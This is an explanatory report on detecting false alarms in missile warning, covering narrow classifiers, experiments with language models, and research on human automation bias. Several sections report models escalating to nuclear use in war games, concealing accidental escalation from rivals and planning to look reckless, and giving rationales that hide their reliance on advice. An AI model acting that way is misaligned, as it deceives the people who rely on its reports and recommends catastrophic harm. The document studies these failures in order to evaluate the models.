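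Even a move between two simulated sites can make a classifier fail. When Aljumaily and colleagues applied their classifier unchanged to a site with different wells, a warmer climate and noisier instruments, its F1 score fell to 0.15 and it labelled every alarm an attack. Refitting the physical model to normal data from the new site raised the score to 0.83, but required 60 simulated three-day periods, or about six months of operation.

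They also simulated an attacker who knew the physical model and falsified seven sensors together so that the relations still balanced. The software detected this attacker in 45% of cases, compared with about 8% by chance, and identified the cause as an attack in only 2%. The 45% may overstate how well the software detects such attacks, because the simulated attacker ignored how slowly the wells warm up and cool down, which probably made some of the attacks easier to detect.

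Sensor faults are much easier to catch when they produce physically impossible readings. *Multivariable Geometric Laplace Transform and Fault Detection in Distributed-Converter Lines* (2026) describes software that recognised a faulty sensor on an electrical line because no real fault at any position on the line could have produced its readings. But the sensor error in the test was random noise, which almost guaranteed success. The paper leaves tests of sensor errors that partly imitate a real fault to future work.

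Physical checks can sometimes expose false data made entirely of genuine measurements. *Self-verifying time-resolved multicomponent gas analysis from raw sensor signals* (2026) replaced 20 seconds of a gas sensor's recording with the same 20 seconds from another recording. A measure of how well the model reproduced the signal rose by less than 7%, which was within its usual variation. The physical residuals revealed the substitution because the gas could not have changed so abruptly at the two joins. A similar check could detect a training tape only at the moment it starts, because a good simulation of an attack obeys physics from then on.

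### Missile tracks

The US Space Force has its own learned system for separating false missile tracks from real ones. In the official Space Force article *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, Sodders (2023) reports that staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and face about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures imply about five real events a month. Hayes cites six to twenty missiles in a single quiet shift, so the two sources must be counting different things.

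Agahi describes False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, Northrop Grumman software that learns from logs of past tracks and analyses dozens of features, including speed, shape and altitude. Sodders reports that in a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software could remove 80% of the false ones "without discarding any real-world events". Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* repeats the 80% figure for the main American infrared warning satellites.

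Removing four in five false tracks would save a lot of work, but it would not make a remaining track likely to be real. It would multiply the odds that a track is real by five. With 1,200 false alarms per real event, that would raise the probability from about 0.08% to 0.4%.

The claim about misses is harder to judge, because Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the trial. If they were as rare as in daily operations, 100,000 tracks would include only about 83 real ones. By the earlier rule for records without failures, a system that missed none of those 83 could still discard up to about 3.5% of real missiles. If half the tracks were real, that limit would be 0.006%. Either figure would apply only to missiles like those in the trial. In Defense News' *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024), John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman,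 said that developers must add new weapons to the training scenarios as other countries build them. The system could therefore misclassify all the first launches of a new missile.

Accounts also differ on how much the software decides. Sodders describes software that presents fewer false events to operators, which suggests that some tracks would never reach a person. Stengel said the software would show the operator a doubtful track and label it as not looking like a real missile. The operator could then catch the software's mistakes, but would still have to look at thousands of tracks a month.

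The Space Force planned to accept the software by March 2025, but public sources do not make clear whether it did. In September 2025, Space Operations Command accepted a new data-processing system for missile warning and claimed that it would improve speed and accuracy. Edwards (2026), in *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making*, mentions AI tools that help warning operators identify tracked threats. No error rates for these systems appear to be public. In a September 2026 request for new software, the Pentagon stated that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects" (quoted in Military Times, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, 2026).

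New satellites will also have new faults. An unreleased Space Force report, described in The Straits Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*, warned of a high probability that serious defects in the next missile-warning satellites would be discovered only in orbit. Logs from older satellites may contain no examples of those defects. More sensitive detectors also produce more false tracks, as Stengel noted. Engineers could refit the software to the new satellites' routine data, as Aljumaily and colleagues did at their new site, but those data would still contain no nuclear attack.

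## Experiments with language models in crises and warning tasks

The Space Force's track software uses features such as speed, shape and altitude. It contains no information about why states launch research rockets or how an enemy would begin a nuclear war. The training data of large language models probably cover both subjects many times, so these models might supply the world knowledge that narrow detectors lack. They would still need current information, such as the day's launch notices, which their training data do not include.

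### Official alerts and calm answers

The closest published test is *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026), which studied Stormwise, an assistant that advises people how to prepare for storms and floods. Stormwise looks up current conditions at a place, fetches any active alerts from the US National Weather Service, and passes both to Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rates the danger and suggests precautions.

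Fadurudeen recorded real alerts over four days in October 2026 and replayed the cases with different prompts, with and without the alerts. The cases included 69 with an active alert and 32 from American cities with no alert. False reassurance, a kind of miss, is an answer that describes conditions as calm or free of threat during an official alert.

| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm on a quiet day | Alarm rated moderate or higher on a quiet day |
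|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts, neutral prompt | 37.7% | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| No alerts, instruction to disclose this | 44.9% | 100% | 46.9% |
| Alerts, neutral prompt | 0% | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| Alerts, the assistant's normal prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the alerts, the model gave false reassurance in 26 of 69 cases. Instructing it to admit that it could not see alerts and to refer people to official sources did not help. It made the admission in 12 answers but gave false reassurance in 31 others. The increase from 26 to 31 is small enough to be due to chance. Extensive general knowledge about floods was not enough for the model to identify the flood threat in Phoenix that afternoon.

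Once the model received the alerts, it stopped giving false reassurance, but with a neutral prompt it still raised some alarm on 28 of the 32 quiet days. It rated 27 of these dangers as minor, so the 87.5% in the table makes the result look worse than it was. Adding one sentence telling the model to report plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency cut the figure to 31.3%. Yet when Fadurudeen removed the same sentence from the assistant's normal prompt, the model raised an alarm on only one quiet day. Something else in that prompt was also preventing false alarms, but Fadurudeen has not identified it.

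The weather service sometimes broadcasts test warnings, marked as tests in a status field that Stormwise did not check. All ten tsunami cases in an early version of the study's data turned out to be tests. Fadurudeen discovered this from an answer in which the model correctly recognised that a test alert did not apply. The model had caught test data in a live feed, the same kind of error that put 1,400 imaginary missiles on American screens in 1979. But this was a single answer, noticed by luck, and a one-line rule that checked the status field would have caught all ten tests.

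The study does not show how well a model distinguishes true alerts from false ones, because a model that treated every alert as true would also have scored zero for false reassurance. The sample is small, with 59 independent weather events and none in the most severe category. Fadurudeen, who built the assistant, was the only person to label the answers. The rate of false reassurance under the normal prompt was 9.1% in the first round of labelling and fell to zero only after Fadurudeen defined the categories more narrowly.

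Two problems would matter in any warning system. An automatic keyword search meant to label the answers found only 4 of the 57 cases of false reassurance, which made the instruction to disclose appear to work. Four requests also failed under the normal prompt, probably because the model ran out of space for its answer. Three of them involved real alerts complex enough to need nearly all of that space.

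### Accidents in a simulated nuclear crisis

A rival state reacts to what it sees, unlike the weather, which is unaffected by forecasts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides declared an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score of up to 1,000, which the models did not see.

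The games included accidents, which worked as follows:

1. A side chose an action at the nuclear level, which began with announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.
2. With a probability of 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation, the program replaced that action with a more extreme one.
3. The new action was one to three steps further up the ladder.
4. The side that had the accident learned that it was one. Its rival saw only the action and, on the next turn, how far it went beyond the declared intention.

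Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited the models to consider this. Some models planned to profit from looking reckless. Payne reports that the models interpreted their rivals' accidents as deliberate, and compares this to the human habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances.

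Whether this was a mistake depends on which model the rival was facing. Across the tournament, accidents changed 46 of about 650 moves, or 7%. GPT-5.2 went well beyond its declared intention in only about 10% of its moves, so a rival that saw it do so had good reason to suspect an accident. Claude went beyond its declared intention in 60% to 70% of its moves in the upper part of the ladder, and accidents could explain at most 15 percentage points of that. A rival that assumed Claude meant it would usually have been right. Both misreadings that Payne quotes are of Claude, so they are weak evidence that the models reasoned badly.

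These accidents resemble the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995 more than the 1983 false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds. The escalation was real and the rival observed it correctly, so only the intent was in doubt.

One of Payne's scenarios came closer to a doubtful warning. Players read that their intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike, and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. Claude, playing against Gemini, noticed that another part of its briefing described the intelligence as moderate "with significant gaps". It reasoned that acting on flawed intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent, and opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, though it later escalated and won. Comparing the two descriptions of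 the intelligence is the kind of cross-checking that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But the game never established whether the warning was true, so its results can't show whether either model judged the warning correctly.

### How often the models used nuclear weapons

At least one side passed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. Claude passed it in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The threshold is a score of 450, and some actions above it are only threats, such as targeting cities and demanding surrender. Payne mentions three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon. The share of games with an actual nuclear strike may therefore be a little below 95%.

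All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring only three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one case and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Some of Payne's footnotes describe these accidents as GPT-5.2's choices.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won three-quarters of its matches. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, testing without a deadline could give a misleading picture of a model meant for missile warning, where there is always one.

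The models may also have been imitating a familiar kind of story. Payne modelled the two states on the Cold War rivals, described one leader as unpredictable, and let the side that escalated further take territory. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. That is alarming if the models would advise a government the same way, but less so if they had simply worked out how to win the game.

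### The same question, five times

A system should assess the same false alarm the same way every time it runs. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured how consistent language models are. Experts wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers inserted different countries and added sentences that raised the pressure, then gave each version to eight models five times with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

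All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. The figure ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Nearly all the nuclear recommendations were for threats, and each model recommended actual nuclear use in under 2% of its answers.

Some of this inconsistency came from the temperature setting. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then picks one partly at random, and temperature controls how random the choice is. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves plenty of room for chance. A lower temperature makes answers more consistent, though Fadurudeen still got answers of varying length to identical cases at a temperature of 0. Consistency also doesn't make a model right. Gemini was the most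 consistent of the eight models on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

The country being advised affected the answers more than the added pressure did. On average across the models, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10% when it advised the United States. The added sentences, which described an existential threat and raised the option of a nuclear strike, changed no model's rate by more than about 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which the scenarios did not mention. This is good evidence that language models use relevant background knowledge without being asked to.

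The scenarios presented their events as facts, so the models never had to use that knowledge to identify a false report. In one scenario, the enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal, and the model has to recommend a response. It cannot ask for more information, which a duty officer would want to do first.

### A launch decision in Japanese

A model can have a fact available without giving it weight, as Touchent (2026) found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* by changing the language of a prompt. Nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a strategy game. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each version 30 times per model.

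| Alpha's position | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | Gemini Pro 3.1, English | Gemini Pro 3.1, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Level | 93% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% | 53% | 13% |

The percentages are the share of runs in which the model launched. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language. Touchent therefore thinks the Japanese effect appears only in models that often did not launch even in English.

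In a second experiment, Touchent separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning, using the version in which Alpha was winning easily. Claude launched in 93% of runs when it was given an English prompt and told to reason in English, in 37% when it was given the same prompt but told to reason in Japanese, and in 7% when both the prompt and the reasoning were in Japanese. A poor translation cannot explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because both prompts were in English.

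The instruction itself had an equally large effect. Without the instruction, Claude launched in 40% of runs in English. Telling it that it must do all its analysis in English more than doubled that rate. If an armed force certified a model with one prompt and later added a harmless-looking sentence, the model could behave quite differently.

Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and its survivors makes human consequences more prominent when a model reasons in Japanese. This is plausible but unproven. In the English runs in which Alpha was winning easily, Claude launched in one of the 13 cases where its reasoning used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. However, a model could use moral words because it was already unlikely to launch. The same model had learned about Hiroshima whichever language it reasoned in. If the language changes how much that knowledge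 affects its decisions, it might also change how much weight the model gives to a possible sensor fault, but nobody has tested this.

### Choosing a response and recognising a false alarm

The nuclear studies measure what models choose to do in a described crisis. That choice depends on both the model's estimate of what is happening and how bad it considers each possible mistake. Two models could assign an alarm the same 9% chance of being real and still recommend different responses, because one gives more weight to the harm of failing to retaliate. Unlike most of the scenarios, the question of whether an alarm is real has a correct answer, since an attack is either under way or not.

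Touchent's game involves no warning. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a strategy game in which language models fight each other. The game includes a signal that can warn a player of an incoming nuclear launch, but the signal never appeared in any recorded match. In all 46 matches that ended in a nuclear strike, only the winner launched, and the loser had no information that a weapon was on its way. How the models would respond to a true or false warning is still unknown.

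No published experiment seems to have given a 2026 language model sensor data from an apparent attack and asked whether the attack was real, though the search for one was limited. The closest results are on fault diagnosis in monitored equipment, where a separate classifier had flagged the fault before the language model saw it.

### Fast progress and unsteady answers

Results for particular models go out of date quickly. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues all tested models older than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the launch experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are older still. A failure by one of these models is evidence about that model and perhaps about how it was trained, but it does not settle what a current model can do.

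Scores on unfamiliar puzzles give some idea of how fast language models are improving. François Chollet began a series of such tests, ARC-AGI, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the player has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Language models solved hardly any of these puzzles for years, but their scores then rose steeply, first on the original version and later on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

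Scores on ARC-AGI weaken the argument that learned systems can cope only with situations like those in their training data. But the ability they measure is less useful for attack warning than the scores suggest, because each ARC-AGI puzzle comes with several solved examples of its rule. A duty officer facing a new kind of fault sees one alarm, has no solved examples, and cannot stage a second alarm to find out how the satellite behaves.

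The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found does not necessarily show poor ability either. If two responses to a crisis are about equally defensible, a model can vary between them without making a mistake. The same model might be much more consistent on a question with a correct answer. Engineers could also run a model several times and take the majority verdict. If each run were right 80% of the time and the runs made their mistakes independently, the majority of five would be right 94% of the time. But all five runs would use the same network and prompt, so a misconception in the training data could lead them all to the same wrong answer.

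### Famous false alarms as exam questions

Testing a model on the data from September 1983 would prove very little about whether it can recognise a false alarm. Accounts of Petrov, the five missiles and the sunlit cloud are almost certainly in the training data, so a correct answer could come from memory. Changing the names and turning five missiles into six would not solve this, because the models are good at matching patterns. Jensen and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by rewriting their historical cases until they no longer described a particular event.

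Every famous nuclear warning case is a false alarm, so a model that called every alarm false would get a perfect score on a test built from them. Training could encourage this response, because people have written a great deal about officers who rightly doubted a warning, and there are no accounts of an officer who wrongly dismissed a nuclear attack.

Models may also learn bad reasoning from the familiar stories. Many retellings list the empty radar screens among Petrov's reasons for doubt, although it was too early for radar to have detected any missiles. A model that learned the story in this form might treat an empty screen as reassuring at any time. Researchers could test for this mistake by giving a model the same empty screen at minute 5 and at minute 15.

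### What a direct test would need

Pairs of cases that differ in a single fact would test a model better than replayed history. Researchers would invent a warning network, write a manual for it and simulate both attacks and false alarms. They would then check whether the model's assessment changed when the fact changed.

| Fact that changes | First version | Second version | How the assessment should differ |
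|---|---|---|---|
| Time of an empty radar screen | Minute 5, before missiles could be in view | Minute 15, when they should be | Only the second is strong evidence of a false alarm |
| Position of the Sun | Behind the satellite | Opposite the satellite, above high cloud | Glare becomes a possible cause in the second, but does not rule out an attack |
| Announced rocket launch | Same site and direction as the track | Same site, but the track turns towards a city | The announcement explains only the first |
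| Source of the second report | An independent radar | A copy of the satellite's own data | The second adds no evidence |

Half of the cases should be real attacks, some of them small or disguised as something harmless. The researchers would have to keep the cases secret, because published ones soon end up in training data. They should also leave certain types of fault out of the manual, to test whether a model can work out a cause that nobody has described to it.

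A model should give a probability of attack, not a recommendation to launch, which would separate its assessment of the evidence from its view of the consequences. It should be able to request a radar report or a maintenance log, with each request using up some of the three minutes that American duty teams have. Researchers should run each case many times, with different wording and in more than one language, and report the worst results as well as the average.

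Comparing three versions of the test would show what world knowledge contributes. One would contain only sensor data, another would add launch notices, the Sun's position and the sensor's history, and a third would include misleading context, such as an announcement an attacker made as cover. Simple consistency rules, a narrow classifier and experienced officers should assess the same cases, because there would be little reason to use a language model if the simple rules did as well.

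The score should be a likelihood ratio. Suppose a model classified 90 of 100 real attacks as real, along with 10 of 100 false alarms that satellites had already reported as attacks. A classification of "real" would then have a ratio of 9, and would raise the probability that the crisis alarm in the earlier worked example was real from 9% to about 47%. A classification of "false" would lower it to about 1%. Such a model could provide a useful second opinion, but far weaker evidence than an independent radar, whose confirmation had a ratio of 990.

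By the earlier rule for records without failures, a model would have to recognise about 300 different attacks without a miss to support a claim that it misses fewer than 1%. Running the same attack 300 times would not count, because a model that misses it once might miss it every time.

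## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

A model that gave useful opinions about alarms would normally pass them to an officer, who could reject them. The officer adds more information if they still judge the evidence independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer working alone would accept 90% of real alarms and 10% of false ones, which gives their acceptance a likelihood ratio of 9. If the officer saw the model's verdict first and leaned towards it, those rates might rise to 98% and 80%. The ratio would then fall to about 1.2, and the officer's approval would add almost no information.

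### Five crises with North Korea

Tao, in *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an undergraduate thesis that put 113 people in a position similar to Petrov's in 1983. The experiment went as follows:

1. Each participant read five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, with 105 seconds for each.
2. Every crisis came with 25 warning indicators, such as a sudden near-silence in communications.
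3. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment based on the same indicators. They believed that a language model trained on military data had produced it, but Tao controlled what it said.
4. Participants estimated the probability of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first with nuclear weapons.
5. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.
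6. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the machine gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended a strike.

| Earlier experience with the machine | Participants who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No machine advice | 8.8% |
| Reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| An obvious false alarm in one of the four | 9.1% |

The groups were small. The only group sizes that fit these percentages and add up to 113 are 34, 35 and 44, with 3, 11 and 4 launches respectively. The main result therefore depends on about eight extra launches, and the true increase could plausibly be from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

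The machine's record gave little basis for this trust. By the earlier rule for records without failures, four correct assessments out of four are compatible with an error rate of up to 53%. Even if the estimate of 67% was correct, the odds of an attack were only 2 to 1, while the earlier worked example required more than 100 to 1 to justify a launch. Participants tended to launch once they put the probability of an attack above about 61%, so anyone who adopted the machine's figure was likely to launch.

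The group that had seen a false alarm was closer to Petrov's position, since he distrusted the new satellites. Its low launch rate is encouraging if these participants examined the indicators more carefully. But they may have started ignoring the machine, which would serve an officer badly in a real attack. To distinguish these explanations, Tao would have needed a case in which the machine was right and the indicators looked harmless, but the summary doesn't mention one.

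Tao acknowledges other limits. The thesis is unpublished, 68% of the participants reported no relevant expertise, and only 9% had military links. No group had a human adviser, so participants may have been deferring to advice in general rather than to a machine. In a real crisis, officers might think harder because more is at stake, but stress and years of good experience with a system might make them more likely to follow its advice.

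Tao also gave the task to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. After four reliable assessments, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. The GPT-4 result is weak evidence on its own, because a split of four launches to none would occur about 9% of the time if the advice made no difference.

In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation described the indicators themselves as alarming and did not mention the advice. An officer who read one of these explanations would have thought the model had found separate grounds for alarm. Tao therefore recommends that armed forces never feed one such system's output into another, although both models are long out of date.

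### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did include human advisers and used a much larger sample: 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from a human analyst or an algorithm, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

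People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They followed the analyst more often than the algorithm when both had been thoroughly tested, but followed the algorithm more often when both were still in testing. People therefore defer to human advice as well as machine advice, so the lack of a human adviser is a gap in Tao's experiment.

Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers in response to an algorithm 25% of the time, compared with 20% for the least knowledgeable and 16% for the most knowledgeable. They interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time after an algorithm's advice, compared with 18% for those who had got every round right.

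These rates include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure how much people relied on advice, not how often it misled them. Relying on it was often reasonable, since participants on average identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing between two answers.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. To measure automation bias more directly, they looked only at the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the algorithm's advice against the picture.

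| In rounds with an algorithm's advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on its advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Kept their answer when its advice was correct | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The advice was wrong in only about half of these rounds. For those rounds alone, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model gives rates of 18% for civilians and 8% for cadets. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians changed theirs almost equally often for both.

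Kahn and colleagues interpret the second row as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from a machine. The figures do not seem to support this. The advice was correct in about half of the rounds, so 45% of all rounds is about 90% of those with correct advice. Many of those participants must already have had the right answer and kept it, especially the cadets, who had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly.

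The comparison also does not show that military training reduced automation bias. The cadets knew more about AI, were better at the task and took part three years after the civilians. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences but say they cannot prove what caused the difference in bias. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, which is how a warning system would cause a miss.

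### Sonar operators without sleep

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which thirty-six active-duty American personnel did a job they had trained for, searching sonar images of the sea floor for dangerous objects. Software circled possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each one. The software's error rates were similar to those of systems in service, whose exact rates are secret.

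When rested, the operators accepted 26.8% of the false cues and rejected 21.7% of the valid ones, so they were about 2.9 times as likely to accept a valid cue as a false one. In the earlier worked example, a check of that quality would raise the probability that the crisis alarm was real from 9% to only 22%. The software did not measurably help the operators, who found 79.4% of the main targets with it and 78.7% without it.

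Smith and colleagues kept the operators awake for about 24 hours. The tired operators did not accept more false cues, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Their average confidence in mistaken detections rose from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. A commander would therefore learn less than usual by asking a tired officer how sure they were.

### The cost of a good record

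In many experiments, people are worse at noticing a machine's mistakes when it has seldom made any. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which this happened quickly. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories with help from what they thought was a new AI product. Its suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

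| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped, but even the most experienced group made mistakes on more than half of the images with a wrong suggestion. They could see the images themselves, so they had enough evidence. The system was simulated, so the study measures how doctors respond to supposed AI advice, not how often they make mistakes in a hospital.

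Part of the explanation is that checking takes effort and seldom finds an error when a system is reliable. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error and trust the system too much. Operators can't learn from their own experience how such a system fails, because a working life is less than 100,000 hours.

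Operators also lose track of the situation when a machine does more of the work. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that more automation reduced workload and improved routine performance but made people worse at taking over after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

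Making a machine less reliable would not solve the problem of weak checking. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more of a machine's failures when it was less reliable, but still detected errors less well than when they did the task by hand. A more reliable machine can also be safer overall, even if its users check it less well. Suppose one system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and its users catch 60% of them, while another makes ten and its users catch only 20%. Users would miss 40 mistakes with the first system and eight with the second.

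That comparison works for routine cases, where there are enough mistakes to count. A learned warning system could perform well on thousands of test launches and then misjudge the first new kind of fault. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns of the same danger in medicine, where a usually reliable system may give a confident answer on an unfamiliar input and a busy doctor may not question it. Doctors reportedly defer most when the machine labels a case normal. If officers do the same, a human check would be least effective at catching real attacks that the system misses.

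Senior officers say they trust a system more when it is more accurate. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers studying at two American war colleges in October 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust in a hypothetical system was 0.59 at the lowest level of precision offered and 0.70 at the highest. This greater trust is sensible, but it may lead officers to check the most accurate systems least. The survey measured attitudes and did not test whether the officers would catch a mistake.

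### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little, as the sonar operators did when they rejected one valid cue in five. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate how good an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect a machine to be flawless and overreact when it makes mistakes. Sometimes they are right to ignore the aid, because advice that is less than about 70–75% reliable may leave them worse off than no advice.

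Frequent false alarms cause a similar problem, known as the "cry wolf" effect. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated drone in which operators responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts when many were false. The software that filters missile tracks could reduce this problem, but officers might then trust the remaining alarms too much.

### What helps people catch mistakes

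*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends combining training, design and procedures. The most striking result supports exposing people to failures during training. In Tao's experiment, people who had seen a single false alarm rarely launched, but they had seen it only minutes before the test. Nobody knows whether the effect would last through years of correct reports.

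First impressions seem to matter, which is a reason to show trainees the machine's failures early. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, a machine's initial reliability affected how much people trusted it, but their trust did not follow later changes in reliability, even with immediate feedback. Trainers should also include cases in which the machine looks wrong but is right, so that trainees do not simply learn to distrust it. These exercises need their own equipment, to avoid another false alarm like the one in 1979.

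Showing people the raw data has had mixed results. It worked for the American officers in 1979 and 1980, but it did not prevent mistakes by the radiologists or by nearly a third of the people in Tao's experiment whose machine had previously been reliable. The difference may be that the officers had data that came by a separate route, while the others had only the evidence that the machine had supposedly used. They could doubt the machine's interpretation, but they had no other data to check it against, and they may have assumed that it had detected a pattern they had missed.

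*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that people correctly accepted 94% of good advice when they saw more of the reasoning behind it and 88% when they saw less, but that seeing more did not make them better at rejecting bad advice. People who saw the fuller explanations rejected less of the bad advice when it came from the more reliable system.

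It also seems sensible to ask for a person's judgement before showing them the machine's. An officer who has already written down "probably glare" has to notice the disagreement when the software reports an attack, and a commander can treat the two opinions as closer to independent. In the aircraft experiments, every participant answered before seeing the machine's advice, so the results cannot show whether this order helped. Participants followed wrong advice less often than in the mammography study, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

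### Time, separate information and authority

Participants in Tao's experiment had 105 seconds for 25 indicators, or about four seconds each if they spent no time comparing them or making the decision. American duty teams have three minutes, which is enough to telephone a radar site but probably not to diagnose a new kind of fault. More time does not guarantee a good check, however. The rested sonar operators spent an average of 103 minutes on each search with the software and still accepted more than a quarter of the false cues.

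Time helps officers most when they can use it to examine information that the machine did not use, such as a launch notice, a maintenance log or a radar report that has not passed through the same software. The Patriot crews of 2003 had little such information, and on the Vincennes it did not reach the person making the decision.

The experiments reveal little about the effect of authority, because participants could reject advice without disobeying anyone. An officer may face orders, impatient superiors and the prospect of punishment for dismissing a real attack as a false alarm. In their study of the cadets, Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Better training would not fix that, because the officers would be following the procedures. Lushenko adds that commanders' attitudes influence whether their subordinates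 adopt AI.

Authority to refuse also depends on what happens if the officer does nothing. An officer who runs out of time has in effect refused if the system fires only after approval, but has let the attack go ahead if the system fires unless someone stops it.

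## What armed forces hand to machines, and the arguments over going further

Navies already let automatic systems fire by default in the last seconds of a ship's defence. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many American and allied ships, has an automatic mode in which it detects incoming objects, classifies them as threats and shoots at them unless a sailor stops it. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the gun's range of about 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, which is too little time for a crew to approve each shot.

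The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023) normally requires senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon, but it exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The crew still makes the important decision of when to switch on the automatic mode. That decision is fairly easy in the open sea with no friendly aircraft nearby, and much harder near an airport.

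### Software ahead of the nuclear decision

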